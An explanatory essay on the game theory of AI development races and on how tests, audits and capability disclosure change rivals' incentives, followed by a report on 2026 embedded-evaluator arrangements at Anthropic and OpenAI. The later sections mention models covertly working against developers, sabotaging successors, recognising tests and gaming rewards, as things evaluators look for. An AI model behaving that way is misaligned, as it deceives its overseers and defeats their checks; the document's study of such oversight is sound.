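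Cooperation can also be easier than in a stag hunt. Suppose that if both sides rush, both systems get built and each could independently cause extinction. The chance of survival is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and if the survivors share power, rushing is worth 0.15 to you. Holding back while the rival rushes is worth 0.2, so holding back is better for you even then.

It is harder to hold back together when a rival thinks the danger is imaginary, because that rival will rush no matter what it expects you to do. Inspections won't change its mind, but evidence of danger might if the rival can check it.

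### What a public test does to the game

Suppose a test that both sides can check indicates that the systems are safe, so neither side expects extinction whatever happens. If its rival holds back, a side now gets 1 by rushing and 0.75 by holding back. If its rival rushes, it gets 0.75 by rushing and 0.5 by holding back. Rushing is worth more in either case, so both sides will rush. If the test is right, this does no harm, because each gets 0.75, the same as if both had held back. If the test is wrong and the original risks still apply, each gets 0.35 instead of the 0.675 it would have got if both had held back.

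If the test instead shows that rushing means certain catastrophe, neither side can gain by rushing.

Real tests usually leave people somewhere in between. Suppose for simplicity that rushing carries a 50% risk, whoever builds first. A test is equally likely to lower that figure to 25% or raise it to 75%. Holding back together always cuts the risk to a fifth, as in Carlsmith's example.

| Risk if anyone rushes | Both hold back | You rush alone | Both rush | The rival rushes alone |
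|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no test) | 0.675 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| 25% (good result) | 0.713 | 0.75 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| 75% (bad result) | 0.638 | 0.25 | 0.188 | 0.125 |

After the good result, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would do better still by holding back together. The test has turned a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. Two rivals who would have held back without the test could expect 0.675. With it, they get 0.563 after a good result and at best 0.638 after a bad one, an average of 0.60. The evidence was free and accurate and both sides read it correctly, yet it left both worse off. This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which covers a single decision-maker, because here each side is also affected by how the other responds to the news.

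The same test can help rivals who would otherwise both have rushed. Without it, they could expect only 0.375. The test raises this to 0.60 if a bad result leads them to hold back, and changes nothing if they rush regardless.

An agreement that both sides can verify and enforce would remove the harm, because neither could rush after a merely encouraging result. The rivals could also agree in advance on what result would let them both proceed. In this example, each side has an incentive to rush alone after any result that brings the risk below about 29%, so without enforcement they would start too early.

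### Races in which information raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

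A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When μ is large, skill decides the race. When it is small, a team can overtake a more skilled rival by cutting corners. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| μ | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
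|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak will cut corners to compensate. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, capped at 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader therefore builds a system with a 70% chance of disaster. Public knowledge is worse than private knowledge in the first row of the table and better in the third, where the teams mind losing less.

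In this model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck in a race between two states. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. By their formula, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when decisiveness is 1, and 88% of the time when it is 10.

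Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, under most conditions, states take more risks in more decisive races. They also find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main illustration. In less decisive races, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, and this outweighs the danger from states that discover they are close.

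Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this race might have been prevented if the Soviet Union had credibly disclosed its real capabilities. By contrast, the launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 was a public demonstration that nobody could dismiss, and it set off a space race. These cases show how the two effects could work, but each has too many other causes to test the model.

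In both models, the information is about capability. The teams already know how much risk each level of precaution carries, and nobody learns whether a finished system is safe. The results therefore don't show that safety audits make races more dangerous. But they do suggest that audits may be risky if they also disclose capability, and a detailed report on a system's risks will usually reveal how capable it is.

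*Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state uses the risky technology only if it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions, both keep the pact out of self-interest. Sharing knowledge can then reduce the pressure to race, depending on what the leader shares and what it gets in exchange.

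### Hirshleifer's result

Public information can leave everyone worse off even when nobody is racing, as Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). In a simplified version of his argument, one farmer's field yields 100 sacks of corn in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and her neighbour's field does the reverse. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Before they know the weather, the farmers can agree to split whatever grows, so each is sure of 50 sacks.

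If a perfect forecast arrives before they have made the agreement, the farmer who is about to have a good year has no reason to share, so one of them will get 100 sacks and the other none. The forecast destroys the insurance without producing any extra corn. Farmers who dislike risk would pay the forecaster to keep quiet until they had signed.

Hirshleifer adds that the conclusion may change if people can use the news to produce more. If the farmers can still choose what to plant, they must weigh a better harvest against the lost insurance. *The Two Faces of Information*, a later economic model, identifies conditions under which public information is undesirable on balance, even though it is precise and free.

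Two AI developers could be in the farmers' position. Suppose each has a different design, exactly one of the designs is safe, and nobody knows which. Before testing, both might agree to use whichever design proves safe and share power, an outcome worth 0.75 to each. If a public test comes first, the owner of the safe design can expect 1 by going ahead alone, and the other developer gets 0.5. The average is still 0.75, but developers who dislike risk would have preferred the agreement.

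Rivals would do better to sign an agreement before they test. Suppressing the test would be a bad solution, because somebody might then build the unsafe design. AI developers, like farmers who can still choose their crops, may gain far more from using the information than they lose when it destroys their insurance.

### Whether visible audits calm rivals

Rohin Shah said in a 2023 note that audits make rivals less likely to race, an effect that the models of capability leave out. Miles Brundage and colleagues had set out a broader version of the idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, which are precise enough for others to test against evidence. They were partly concerned with how a developer could tell whether its competitors were cutting corners on safety.

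The proposals included outside audits, rewards for people who find faults, shared records of incidents, logs of how developers built a system, and precise measurement of the computing power a project used. Some would provide evidence about a system and others about its developer's conduct. A log can show that a company ran every test it promised, even if those tests could not detect a misaligned model.

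In the two-player game, an audit of the rival's system gives you a reason to hold back only if the rival's victory would be acceptable to you. Suppose a world led by the rival is worth 0.8 to you instead of 0.5, as it might be if the rival is another company in your own country. If the rival rushes and its system carries a 60% risk, rushing is worth 0.41 to you and holding back 0.32. If a trustworthy audit lowers your estimate of that risk to 20%, rushing is worth 0.57 and holding back 0.64, so it becomes better for you to let the rival go first.

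If a world led by the rival is worth only 0.5 to you, rushing and holding back are each worth 0.5 even when the rival's system is proven perfectly safe, so the proof gives you no reason to hold back. Audits are therefore more promising between competing companies than between hostile governments, which are also the rivals least likely to trust the auditor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower development of advanced AI, with embedded evaluators as a first step. These are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

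Embedded evaluators can examine a model long before release. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of finished models couldn't have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. A misaligned model that is still used only inside the company might also sabotage its successor. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims, and warns that this work may achieve little if it barely influences the developer's decisions.

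In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company said it couldn't publish all the relevant evidence itself because some was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Outsiders would instead have to rely on the evaluators' evidence and conclusions.

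How much the evaluators may publish is therefore crucial. Amodei had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions: evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it redacted confidential information but didn't seek to approve the full text. Reuters also reported that what companies regard as trade secrets can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

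Rivals also need to trust that the evaluators are independent. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that other evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

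CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, including Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks, each of which bears on alignment in a different way:

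| Assessor | Task | What the work could show about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Look for models that covertly work against their developers, and check whether safeguards would notice | Direct evidence of misalignment, if Apollo finds any |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Some direct evidence, and some about whether staff would catch misbehaviour |
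| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | How far to trust those tests |
| Goodfire | Analyse models during training to find and correct faults | Possible causes of misalignment, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's part involves six people for four months. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will examine whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game rewards, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

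If Apollo catches a model undermining its developers, that will be strong evidence of misalignment. A clean report would be weaker evidence of alignment, because a model can recognise tests and Apollo won't see everything. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may talk to. OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not just because the information is unfavourable. It may also limit the evidence Apollo publishes to support its conclusions.

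Apollo has, however, secured the right to explain publicly the conditions it worked under and the limits they imposed. A rival who reads its report can therefore tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing or was unable to look. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

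METR now works with Anthropic and OpenAI. If it applied similar standards to both, each company might have more reason to believe a good report about the other. Companies may resist sharing an evaluator, since it could carry secrets between them. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

### The accord, the audit law and the dialogue with China

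Leading AI companies also promised to use independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. According to ITPro, OpenAI described its commitment as independent assessments of its "safety controls". An auditor of such controls might establish that a company restricts its models' internet access and responds to alarms. A rival would then learn something about the company's conduct, but it wouldn't learn whether a model is aligned unless the auditor also tested the model.

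The same limit applies to an audit law, such as the one in Illinois. Such a law can make it harder for a company to drop its audits when a competitor gets ahead, which helps anyone deciding whether to hold back. But if auditors check only whether a company has followed its own safety plan, they will learn about a model's aims only as far as the plan requires good tests of them.

Governments have even less to inspect. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI. The American announcement also included a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. An incident report can show that a system has behaved dangerously, but neither talks nor incident reports can establish that a system is aligned.

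Such a report would also reveal less than a safety case. A government could describe what an AI agent did, and let the other side examine the damage, without disclosing how the developer trained the agent. In the two-player game, such evidence could persuade a rival who had believed there was no danger to consider holding back.
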